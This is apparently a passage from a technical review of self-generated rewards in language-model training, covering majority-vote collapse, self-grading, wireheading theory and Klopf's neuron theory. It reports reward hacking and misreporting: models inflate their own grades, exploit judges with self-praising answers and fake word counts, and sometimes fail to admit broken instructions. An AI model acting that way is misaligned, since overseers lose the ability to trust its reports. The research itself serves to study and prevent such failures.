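Rewarding plain confidence raised eight of nine writing scores above those of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, and the corrected reward raised all nine. On literature and arts, the score rose from 63.1 after fine-tuning to 64.6 with plain confidence and 67.8 with the correction. The model's entropy also fell more slowly with the correction. Other language models scored the writing, so the results depend on those models' scoring criteria.

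The corrected reward is only partly intrinsic. It is based on what the model learned from a collection of good texts. Wang and colleagues also put a reference text from the collection into each group of rollouts, which raised the average that the model's own texts had to beat. Removing the reference text lowered most scores, usually by less than a point. Removing the comparison with the earlier model lowered scores by more on most tests.

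### How wrong votes can still help

Training improves the majority answers, which would not happen if it only sharpened the answer to each question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the test-time training by Zuo and colleagues raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches. The algorithm adds up the parameter updates from all the questions in a batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question. It matters mainly if the errors from many wrong votes shift the parameters in the same direction.

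The difference between shared and unrelated errors grows with batch size. The sum of 100 pushes of length 1 has a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that pushes based on correct labels shared a small component in the same direction, which dominated in batches of more than about 50 questions. The errors from wrong majority votes had no more in common than pushes from random rewards.

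They measured the result with the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between majority-vote and answer-key updates was about 1 on all five models they tested. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left it at 1. Flipping the same share by length, with the longest right answers marked wrong and the shortest wrong answers marked right, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from correctness.

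This helps explain why confidence rewards fail as they do. Brevity and repetition raise the reward on every question, so the errors they cause add up instead of cancelling. For self-certainty, the cosine was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After controlling for length, it was 0.97 on that model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority vote and tested it on hard problems that were not in the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples would produce by chance. But training on the answer key raised the accuracy of majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority vote raised it only to 77.2%.

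A run of twenty updates is too short to explain the collapse. The errors did accumulate slightly faster from one update to the next than unrelated errors would, and the model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, which the researchers did not analyse. Collapse may begin when the errors stop being specific to each question and become shared across questions. Giving the same answer to every question would be a shared error, but nobody has yet measured the updates during a collapse.

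He and colleagues report a smaller example of learning that carries over to other problems. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, the same two problems had also improved in the experiment with 25 problems. The model's confidence already favoured the correct answer for both, so almost any training that made the model more decisive might have helped.

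### Small sets of questions

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with the three smallest sets three times, and the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

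They attribute this to the model memorising answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that its policy drifted about twice as far from the starting point with 512 problems as with 32. The scoring formula may also contribute. Once all eight rollouts for a question agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects training. With only 32 questions, the rollouts can soon agree on all of them, and training then practically stops. A set of thousands keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree.

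Test-time training normally uses small sets of problems. He et al. trained the model on the 40 problems from a 2023 competition. Its accuracy on those problems rose and then stabilised, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When a model was trained on the 17,000 problems, its accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

In a more extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, but the model's scores on other competition problems had gone up, so correct labels cannot explain the gain. The model belongs to the Qwen family, in which Shao and colleagues had found large gains from random rewards, so the gain may have little to do with the votes.

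The small set prevented a general collapse, but it did not correct the model's wrong answers to those 32 problems, and the model became nearly unanimous in them. This is a serious drawback for test-time training, because the user needs the answers to the training questions and can no longer use the model's confidence to detect mistakes. He and colleagues caution in the conference version of their paper that their "safe" conditions are not universal guarantees.

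### Collapse time as a measure of the starting model

Models differ widely in how long they train before collapsing. He et al. define the collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They compared each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with an answer key.

| Model | Collapse step | Gain from the answer key (percentage points) |
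|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

The models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training. This makes sense if both depend on how often a model's favoured answers are right at the start. The collapse step matched the gains better than a common alternative measure, the difference between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. With settings that speed up the collapse, testing all seven models took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them on the answer key. However, those settings made the three earliest collapses come at steps 14, 19 and 22, which are too close together to distinguish the weaker models well.

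Seven models is a small sample, and five of them belong to one family. The claim that the test needs no answer key is also questionable, because measuring reward accuracy requires comparing the votes with the true answers. Someone without the answers could watch for the majority-vote reward to approach 1, but that also happened in the stable run with 32 problems.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the starting model that explains why some models did worse than others. They found that the models that did badly often reached right answers through reasoning that did not support them. The variety of a model's answers did not predict how well it did, since Llama models produced more varied answers than Qwen models but learned less that carried over to new problems.

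Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before training it on majority vote, by training it first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The model then improved substantially under majority vote, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not improve. Training on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help. The worked examples included only those with correct final answers, so the intrinsic reward succeeded after the model had already learned from checked solutions.

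### Checks outside the model

He and colleagues conclude that training can continue for long only if rewards come from outside the model, and they survey ways to get such rewards without human labels. Many tasks are hard to do but easy to check. A computer can run a program on a set of tests in moments, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof in seconds. Unlabelled text can also be used to check whether the model predicted the next word correctly.

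The advantage of these checks is that training the model does not change them. If a model becomes certain that a faulty proof is correct, majority vote and self-certainty may both reward the model more, but Lean will still reject the proof. These checks are still proxies. A program can pass every test and fail on an untested case, and a proof checker does not verify that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Predicting text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes.

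The best evidence that external rewards last longer comes from answer keys. Training the same model on the same problems with an answer key avoided the decline that He et al. saw with majority vote. Rahman et al. also found that replacing checked answers with intrinsic rewards caused severe failures in long training. But answer keys contain the labels that researchers hope to do without, and He et al. did not compare how long training lasts when the reward comes from compilers, proof checkers or unlabelled text.

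They ran their own test of an easy check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 4 make 24 as 2 × 3 × 4. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. They trained two Qwen3 models for 500 to 600 steps, and both did much better with this check as the reward than with average log-probability. Around step 200, the smaller model's reward accuracy dropped as it began to exploit the check, but accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5.

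In this method the model judged its own solutions, but a simple program could have checked them. That makes the reward intrinsic by the criterion of origin, even though He and colleagues present it as a case study of external reward. Training was also shorter than the 1,000 steps that majority vote lasted at its most stable settings. The result suggests that a model's judgement is a better reward when the task is easy to check, but it gives little evidence of how long an independent check would last. The quality of the judgement also depended on the instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried, whereas a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and rose from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

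## Letting a model grade its own work

Researchers can ask a model to write a grade for its own output, such as "correct" or a score out of ten, and use that as the reward instead of reading confidence from the model's probabilities. This works for summaries and essays as well as for mathematics. The risk is that training can change the grade as easily as the work, because the model writes both.

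### Judging compared with producing

The case for self-grading is that recognising good work may be easier than producing it. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models a few words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asking them to use all the words in a sentence about an everyday scene. People checked the sentences, and the model that wrote them also judged whether each one met the requirement.

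| Model size (parameters) | Acceptable sentences | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% |

Models of every size judged sentences correctly more often than they produced acceptable ones, but the comparison favors judging because it only required a yes or no answer. Since 73% of the smallest model's sentences were unacceptable, a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 73% of the time. Only the largest model did better than a constant answer. A judge is useful as a reward only if it says "yes" more often to good answers than to bad ones, and these percentages are not enough to determine that.

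The training results are better evidence. Pang and colleagues asked a frozen copy of the 780-million-parameter model whether each answer was correct, and gave the model being trained a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Rewarding actual correctness instead raised it to about 43.9%, so self-grading achieved a little under half of that gain. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, also reports gains of 15% on school arithmetic and 14% on programming with newer 3-billion-parameter models.

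### Three generations of a self-rewarding model

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early system in which the judge changed during training. The system started with Meta's Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. An algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization then made the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

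| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before self-grading | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model got better at both writing and judging, but most of its improvement as a judge came from training based on human rankings. It agreed with such rankings 65.1% of the time before Yuan and colleagues trained it on 1,630 judgments that matched them. That training raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-grading raised it by another 3.

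Another language model, GPT-4, picked the winners, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. But their own blind comparison on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. Gains in mathematics were small, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in that area. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

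This design removes the most direct incentive for inflated grades. The training pairs contain only answers, so training never reinforces writing a high score. If the model gave every answer a 5, no answer would be best or worst, so there would be no pairs to train on.

### When a generous grade pays more

A model has an incentive to inflate its grades if the grade is the reward and the algorithm also reinforces the writing of the grade. Suppose a model's summaries deserve 0.6 and it grades them honestly. Learning to write better summaries might raise the honest grade to 0.7, a gain of 0.1, but writing "1.0" under the same summary gains 0.4 at once. If the algorithm compares each reward with a running average of 0.6, it reinforces the inflated grade four times as strongly as the better summary.

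Once the model always writes "1.0", the running average also approaches 1. Every summary then gets the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from the reward, even if its summaries are bad.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ting, states formally when controlling a reward beats doing the task. In their model, the designer cares about the true state of the world, but the learner's reward depends only on an observation of it. A task action can affect the observation only by changing the state. A manipulating action can affect the observation directly. The theorem has three conditions:

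- The manipulating action a_w has an expected reward of 1, the maximum, in every state.
- No task action has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For every task action a,

Q*(s, a_w) − Q*(s, a) ≥ 1 − r_task > 0.

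With a discount of 0.9, manipulating at every step earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most that any policy can earn. If r_task is 0.7, a learner that does the task once and then manipulates forever earns at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. Doing the task reduces that step's reward by at least 0.3, and the learner can never make up the loss because it cannot earn more than 1 per step.

The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, so its main use is to make them explicit. If honest work already earns a perfect grade, the second condition fails and the model has no incentive to inflate its grade. The theorem also doesn't imply that the work will be bad, because when a model writes an answer and then a grade, any answer followed by a 1 earns the maximum reward, whether the answer is excellent or nonsense.

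### The grade inflation experiments

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external score measured performance on each task. For summaries this was ROUGE, which counts how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions:

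| Condition | Does the model write a grade? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from connecting the grade to the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score.

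The effect was clearest in Llama's summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks under Selfgrade, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Both results fit the theorem, under which a model can earn full reward whether its answers are good or bad.

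Inflation under Selfgrade reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a model expects less reward from honest work on an ambiguous task, which makes a guaranteed 1 more attractive early in training. The measure may also explain much of the difference. If a model always gives itself a 1, its inflation is 1 minus its external score, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly cannot exceed 0.20. ROUGE scores are low even for reasonable summaries, because two good summaries can use different words. A fair reader might give 0.7 to a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2.

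Separating the grade from the reward helped more on some tasks than others. In the Honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic, but still about 0.55 on summaries. If those summaries scored about 0.20, as in the Control condition, their average grade was about 0.75. Connecting the grade to the reward would then have raised the average grade by roughly 0.2 and lowered the quality of the summaries by 0.15. The name "Honest" is slightly misleading, since the condition removed the reward for generous grading but didn't reward accurate grading.

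### Inflation without deception

These results do not show that the models intended to deceive anyone. Consider a program that ignores the task and picks a grade of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability. Its average reward is 0.8, so the algorithm makes 1.0 more likely and 0.6 less likely each time they come up. Eventually the program almost always picks 1.0. A language model could learn to inflate its grades in the same way, without representing what a grade means or how it affects reward.

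Evidence of deception would have to show that the model could tell its work was bad. For example, it might grade the same summaries accurately when nothing depended on the grade. There is little sign of this for summaries in the Honest condition, where the grades were still far above the external scores. Whether a model trained this way would seek high grades for their own sake is a separate question.

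The experiments show that a grade can stop carrying information within 500 rounds if the model both writes it and receives it as reward. They used only two fairly small models and one very simple form of manipulation. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist inflation or find subtler ways to exploit the grade.

### A frozen judge

One remedy is to have a frozen copy of the model do the grading. Training then can't change how the copy grades a given answer, but it can still shift the model's answers to exploit the copy's mistakes.

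In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested this on Countdown, the number puzzle that He and colleagues also used. A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each solution was correct. It saw only the final answer, so the learner could not sway it with commentary. The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With the three less explicit sets, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions at first, but the learner later found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the self-reward diverged from the true reward. With the most explicit set, the learner improved by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked the solutions.

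On simple integrals, the learner improved even though the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of solutions. In a harder experiment, the model wrote its own practice problems and a frozen copy of it marked the solutions. The model's score on a university integration contest rose to 43%, an improvement of 8%, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think the fixed judge probably prevented further gains.

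Using a separate judge is not enough if the judge accepts a model's claims about the quality of its own answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with judges deliberately biased towards answers that praised themselves. After a certain point, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour with a judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. During training, answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria even when they lacked the requested explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores.

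### A judge that learns with the policy

Training the judge can correct the mistakes that a learner exploits, but this depends on what the judge learns from. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and trains on those grades. This addresses the problem of a judge that stops improving, but the standard for good judgments still comes from the model itself.

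In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound recordings compares its own attempts in pairs, and each attempt earns reward according to how often it wins. The model cannot inflate every attempt's grade, because one attempt's win is another's loss. It can still prefer the wrong attempt, and the method also adds a reward for checked outcomes.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own grading criteria could write a few trivial ones. The paper therefore adds a reward for meeting a reference set of criteria that the model did not write.

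A stronger approach rewards the self-grade for being accurate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They had trained this verifier, also a language model, on proofs scored 0, 0.5 or 1 by mathematicians. To make the self-grades more reliable, they gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The self-assessment earns most when its score matches the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. If its analysis is otherwise sound, the rewards are:

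| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward | Reward if the self-grade were the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The model now loses 0.24 in reward for a false claim of success, and it can earn more than that on a failed proof only by fixing it. The verifier also has to improve as the proofs do, so Shao and colleagues retrained it on new proofs. In the last two rounds they replaced human labels with automatic ones, based on many separate verifications of each proof, and found that these agreed well with expert judgments. Mathematicians checked the final model's best proofs and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. The verifier's standard originally came from experts, so the model did not improve entirely on its own.

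*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) applies the same principle with an answer key. The model earns reward when it correctly labels its final answer as right or wrong.

### Grades kept out of the answer's reward

A developer can also record a model's self-grade without using it to reward the answer. The model then gains nothing by grading itself generously, but its grades don't necessarily become accurate, as the Honest condition showed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on whether its answer followed instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and the report never affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore report that it cheated without losing any reward it got by cheating.

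In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths for a weak judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by putting the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whatever the real count. The same judge graded the model's reports on its own behaviour, yet those reports became more accurate during training.

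Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare probabilities to explain why a model might cheat on a task but admit it in its report. If a real solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the report might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick it used, so if the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

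This argument works best when the model can identify what it did wrong. Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may report honestly on what developers ask about but leave out problems they did not think to ask about. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model could have a reason to inflate its grade, even one that never enters the reward, if it understood that the grade may affect whether people trust or deploy it.

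## The neuron that seeks excitation

The rewards discussed so far all come from formulas that turn a learner's surprise, confidence or grades into a number. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) proposed that brains need no such formula, because a neuron's excitation is already its reward. Each neuron would learn separately to get more excitation and less inhibition. The idea helped revive research on reinforcement learning, but the researchers who took it up soon gave their artificial neurons a separate reward signal. Without that signal or some other restraint, neurons that learn to get excitation can simply excite each other.

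### Excitation as the goal

A neuron has a voltage across its membrane. Excitatory input moves the voltage towards the level at which the neuron fires, a change called depolarization. Inhibitory input usually moves it the other way, which is called hyperpolarization. Both kinds of input arrive at synapses, the contacts between neurons, and each synapse has a strength, or weight.

A. Harry Klopf, who wrote the theory at a US Air Force laboratory, arrived at it through an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks of elements that adapt to their surroundings, and Klopf took people to be hedonists, so he suggested that neurons might be hedonists too. Depolarization would be their pleasure and hyperpolarization their pain. Here, a system "seeks" a state if feedback moves it towards that state, so a neuron can seek excitation without wishing for anything.

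Biologists at the time commonly held that the goal of behaviour is homeostasis, keeping temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities within safe limits. Klopf argued that animals instead maximize excitation minus inhibition, and that they stay alive as a means to that end. He supposed that the limbic system and hypothalamus, which monitor the body's needs, are wired to excite the rest of the brain when the body's state improves and inhibit it when that state worsens. A hungry animal's neurons would then get more excitation if the animal ate. If evolution had wired these regions differently, the same neurons could learn to starve the animal.

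### The learning rule

In Klopf's model, a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Excitatory weights are positive and inhibitory weights are negative. Firing makes every synapse that was active at the time eligible for change. The neuron's input over roughly the next second then determines which synapses change:

- If excitation outweighs inhibition, the eligible excitatory synapses get stronger.
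- If inhibition outweighs excitation, the eligible inhibitory synapses get stronger.

The size of the change is roughly proportional to the net input. Klopf took the timing from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, where food or a shock has the most effect when it follows the signal by about 400 milliseconds, and none when it follows by more than a few seconds.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and three active inputs, with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1. The weights add up to 1.0, so the neuron fires. If a net excitation of 0.5 follows and the weights change by a fifth of that amount, the excitatory weights rise to 0.7 and 0.6. The same inputs now add up to 1.2, and the neuron fires more readily. If a net inhibition of 0.5 follows instead, the inhibitory weight becomes −0.2. The inputs then add up to 0.9, and the neuron stays silent.

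Synapses change only after the neuron fires, so inhibition stops growing once it is just strong enough to silence the neuron. Klopf used this to explain habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated stimulus but responds again if the stimulus changes slightly. Many neurons trigger their own inhibition when they fire, and they gradually stop responding unless enough excitation arrives to outweigh it. Klopf also used this to explain curiosity. Once familiar stimuli no longer excite the neurons, the animal has to find new stimuli to excite them.

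A neuron could increase its excitation more easily by setting all its inhibitory weights to zero and all its excitatory weights to their maximum. Klopf called this solution trivial and excluded it, because a neuron that did this could not learn anything useful. It would amount to wireheading within a single cell. The learning rule avoids this by changing weights only in response to what happens after the neuron fires.

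Klopf added another protection, called zerosetting. A synapse that is active both when the neuron fires and when the reinforcing input arrives does not change. Without this rule, a synapse could grow stronger just because its input repeated, whatever the consequences of firing.

### The evidence Klopf offered

Klopf relied on experiments in which other researchers had passed weak currents through animals' brains. In rats, five to ten minutes of current that depolarized neurons in the cortex raised their firing rate for up to five hours afterwards, while current in the opposite direction lowered it. In rabbits, a depolarizing current over the motor cortex made the animals move a limb in response to sights and sounds that had no effect before. The animals kept responding for up to half an hour after the current stopped, but only to stimuli that the researchers had presented while it was on.

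These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for its central claim. The current flowed before, during and after each firing, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of excitation after firing. The psychologist Donald Hebb had already proposed in 1949 that a synapse gets stronger when it repeatedly helps a neuron fire, and that idea would explain the results about as well.

A closer test used nearly 250 neurons in unanaesthetized rats. The researchers presented a sound or a touch shortly before applying the current, so that excitation or inhibition followed the neuron's response. About half of the neurons that changed behaved as Klopf's theory predicts. The other half did the opposite, responding less after a depolarizing current and more after a hyperpolarizing one. Klopf suggested that the artificial current might have distorted the results, since no such "inverse" neurons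 had appeared in experiments with more natural excitation. He kept a single type of neuron in his theory, but accepted that if inverse neurons were real, it would need a second type that seeks inhibition.

### Is excitation felt as pleasure?

Klopf also claimed that felt pleasure is the same thing as depolarization. On this view, one depolarizing neuron is an elementary pleasure and one hyperpolarizing neuron an elementary pain, while anger, vision and every other experience are patterns of the two. People do not feel what happens in most of their neurons, so Klopf placed awareness in the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brain. The intensity of pleasure would be roughly proportional to

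Δ = Q(D) − Q(H),

where Q(D) is the number of neurons depolarizing there and Q(H) the number hyperpolarizing. If 600 million were depolarizing and 400 million hyperpolarizing, Δ would be +200 million and the person would feel pleasure. Klopf used the formula to explain why soldiers sometimes feel no pain from severe wounds: the excitation of fighting outweighs the inhibition from the injury.

The formula is difficult to test because nobody had measured Δ, and Klopf expected that no reliable physiological indicator of pain would ever be found. Seizures that spread across the brain also fit the formula poorly, since they involve massive excitation but usually cause a loss of consciousness instead of intense pleasure. Klopf's explanation of how separate cells produce a single mind was only speculation about electromagnetic fields and the wave properties of matter.

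The learning rule does not depend on the claim about feeling, because a neuron could strengthen its synapses after excitation whether or not anyone felt anything. The machine-learning researchers who adopted the rule dropped the claim.

### What machine learning took from it

In the late 1970s the US Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess Klopf's ideas. Andrew Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton later as a graduate student. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that their first surprise was how little research existed on learning by trial and error. Many people thought they were studying it, but their programs were learning from corrections.

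A correction specifies what a unit's output should have been, while a reward indicates only how well things went. A reward can be given without knowing the right answer, or even what the unit did. According to Barto, Klopf's hypothesis was essentially the law of effect applied to a single neuron. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed this law in the early twentieth century. It holds that responses become more likely when satisfaction follows them and less likely when discomfort does.

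Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, concluded that the approach was promising. They demonstrated small networks that searched for the most rewarding response to each situation without a teacher supplying the answers. They left larger networks for tasks such as vision and speech to future work.

The idea of eligible synapses also survived. Consequences often arrive late, and by then other inputs may be active, so a synapse needs some record of its part in an earlier firing. Modern algorithms call this record an eligibility trace and usually let it fade over time. For a unit that fires with probability p, a common form of the rule is

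e ← λ·e + (y − p)·x

w ← w + α·δ·e

Here x is the input at one synapse, w is the synapse's weight, and e is its trace. The output y is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise, λ sets how slowly the trace fades, α is the learning rate, and δ is the reward prediction error.

Suppose a unit has a 40% chance of firing, and it fires when x = 1. The trace becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With λ = 0.9 and no further input, it fades to 0.486 after two steps. If a prediction error of +1 arrives then and α is 0.1, the weight rises by about 0.049. An error of −1 would lower it by the same amount. If the unit had stayed silent, the trace would have started at −0.4, and a good outcome would have made firing less likely. The unit can therefore learn to stay silent when silence leads to good outcomes. A neuron that follows Klopf's rule can't learn this directly, because its synapses change only after it fires.

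Klopf's influence on temporal-difference learning was less direct. These methods, which Sutton developed, train predictions of future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. Klopf had pointed out that the same input can be both a consequence of earlier firing and a cue for later firing. In a maze, for example, the sight of the last corner could reward the turn before it, and the sight of that turn could reward an earlier one. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) traces the research to this emphasis on sequences of events. But Klopf's rule contains no explicit prediction of future reward, and in 1959 Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used a method closer to Sutton's.

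### A separate line for reward

Klopf gave the neuron no special input for reward. Earlier designs had one, and Klopf objected that it separated a "teacher" from the rest of the system. If ordinary excitation is the reward, any neuron or event in the environment can serve as the teacher.

The drawback is that each input then helps determine whether the neuron fires now and also determines whether its last firing is reinforced. For example, if one unit in the can-collecting robot closes the gripper, then when the robot picks up a can, the scale in the bin sends that unit excitation as a reward. The excitation may also make the unit fire, so the gripper closes again on nothing. Klopf recognised that the two roles would interfere and thought this was visible in people, who may react inappropriately just after a great disappointment, but expected learning to reduce the interference.

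In their 1981 report, Barto and Sutton list a conflict between the selecting and reinforcing functions of input among the problems with their early models, some of which used changes in ordinary input as reinforcement. They removed the cause of this conflict by turning to models with specialized input lines for reinforcement. In the robot, the count from the scale would reach the gripper unit on a separate line that changes the unit's weights but doesn't make it fire.

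By 1983 they and Charles Anderson had developed this into the actor-critic architecture and trained it to balance a pole on a moving cart. The actor chooses the actions. The critic receives a penalty when the pole falls, learns to predict that penalty, and sends the actor a signal at every step, so the actor can learn from a bad move well before the pole falls.

Barto and Sutton kept the idea that each unit learns from the consequences of its own activity, but they replaced Klopf's definition of a good consequence. In Klopf's theory, activation is reward, so a highly excited neuron has succeeded by definition. In the actor-critic architecture, activation on one line carries a reward signal, and the excitation of the actor's units does not itself count as reward. The signal can therefore be wrong, but the designer can correct it. Experiments on dopamine can test whether brains have a comparable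 line.

### Neurons that excite each other

The danger of using excitation as reward is easiest to see with two neurons that excite each other. When the first fires, it helps the second fire, and the second then sends excitation back. In Klopf's theory, this excitation rewards the first neuron for firing, so the synapses that contributed to the firing get stronger.

Under a simplified rule, the weight in each direction grows by a tenth on every cycle. Proportional growth is a reasonable approximation because, in Klopf's model, a stronger synapse delivers a larger excitation, which causes a larger change. The rule leaves out zerosetting, inhibition and any upper limit on the weights. In this example, both weights start at 0.5, the threshold is 1, and outside input makes up the difference at first.

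| Cycle | Weight in each direction | Outside input needed to fire the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.07 | None |

The weights almost double in seven cycles, since 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95. From the eighth cycle, each neuron can make the other fire without outside input, so the pair keeps firing after that input stops. Both neurons receive as much excitation as the loop can deliver, but their activity no longer depends on anything outside the loop. Similarly, a language model can get the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question.

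Hebb's rule has a similar problem. *The Predictive Brain* (1994) explains that weights under this rule can grow without bound, and that models typically prevent this by limiting a neuron's total synaptic strength. How a model applies the limit affects what the neuron learns.

Such a limit doesn't necessarily stop the loop from taking over. Suppose each neuron's total weight must stay at 1 and is at first split equally between its partner and the outside input. If the partner's weight grows by a tenth on each cycle, and both weights are then scaled down in proportion to restore the total, the partner's share rises from 50% to 66% after seven cycles and 91% after 24. The weights no longer grow without bound, but the neuron still comes to respond mainly to its partner.

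Zerosetting would stop the simplest version of the loop, because a synapse that both triggers a neuron and delivers its reward could not change. Two different groups of inputs could still reinforce each other, as Klopf described in epilepsy.

### Klopf's account of epilepsy

When researchers froze a small patch of a rabbit's cortex, the damaged tissue began to produce epileptic activity. The corresponding patch on the other side of the brain, called the mirror focus, then became abnormally active too. The mirror focus depended on the damaged side at first, but after about a week its abnormal activity continued even if the researchers removed the original patch.

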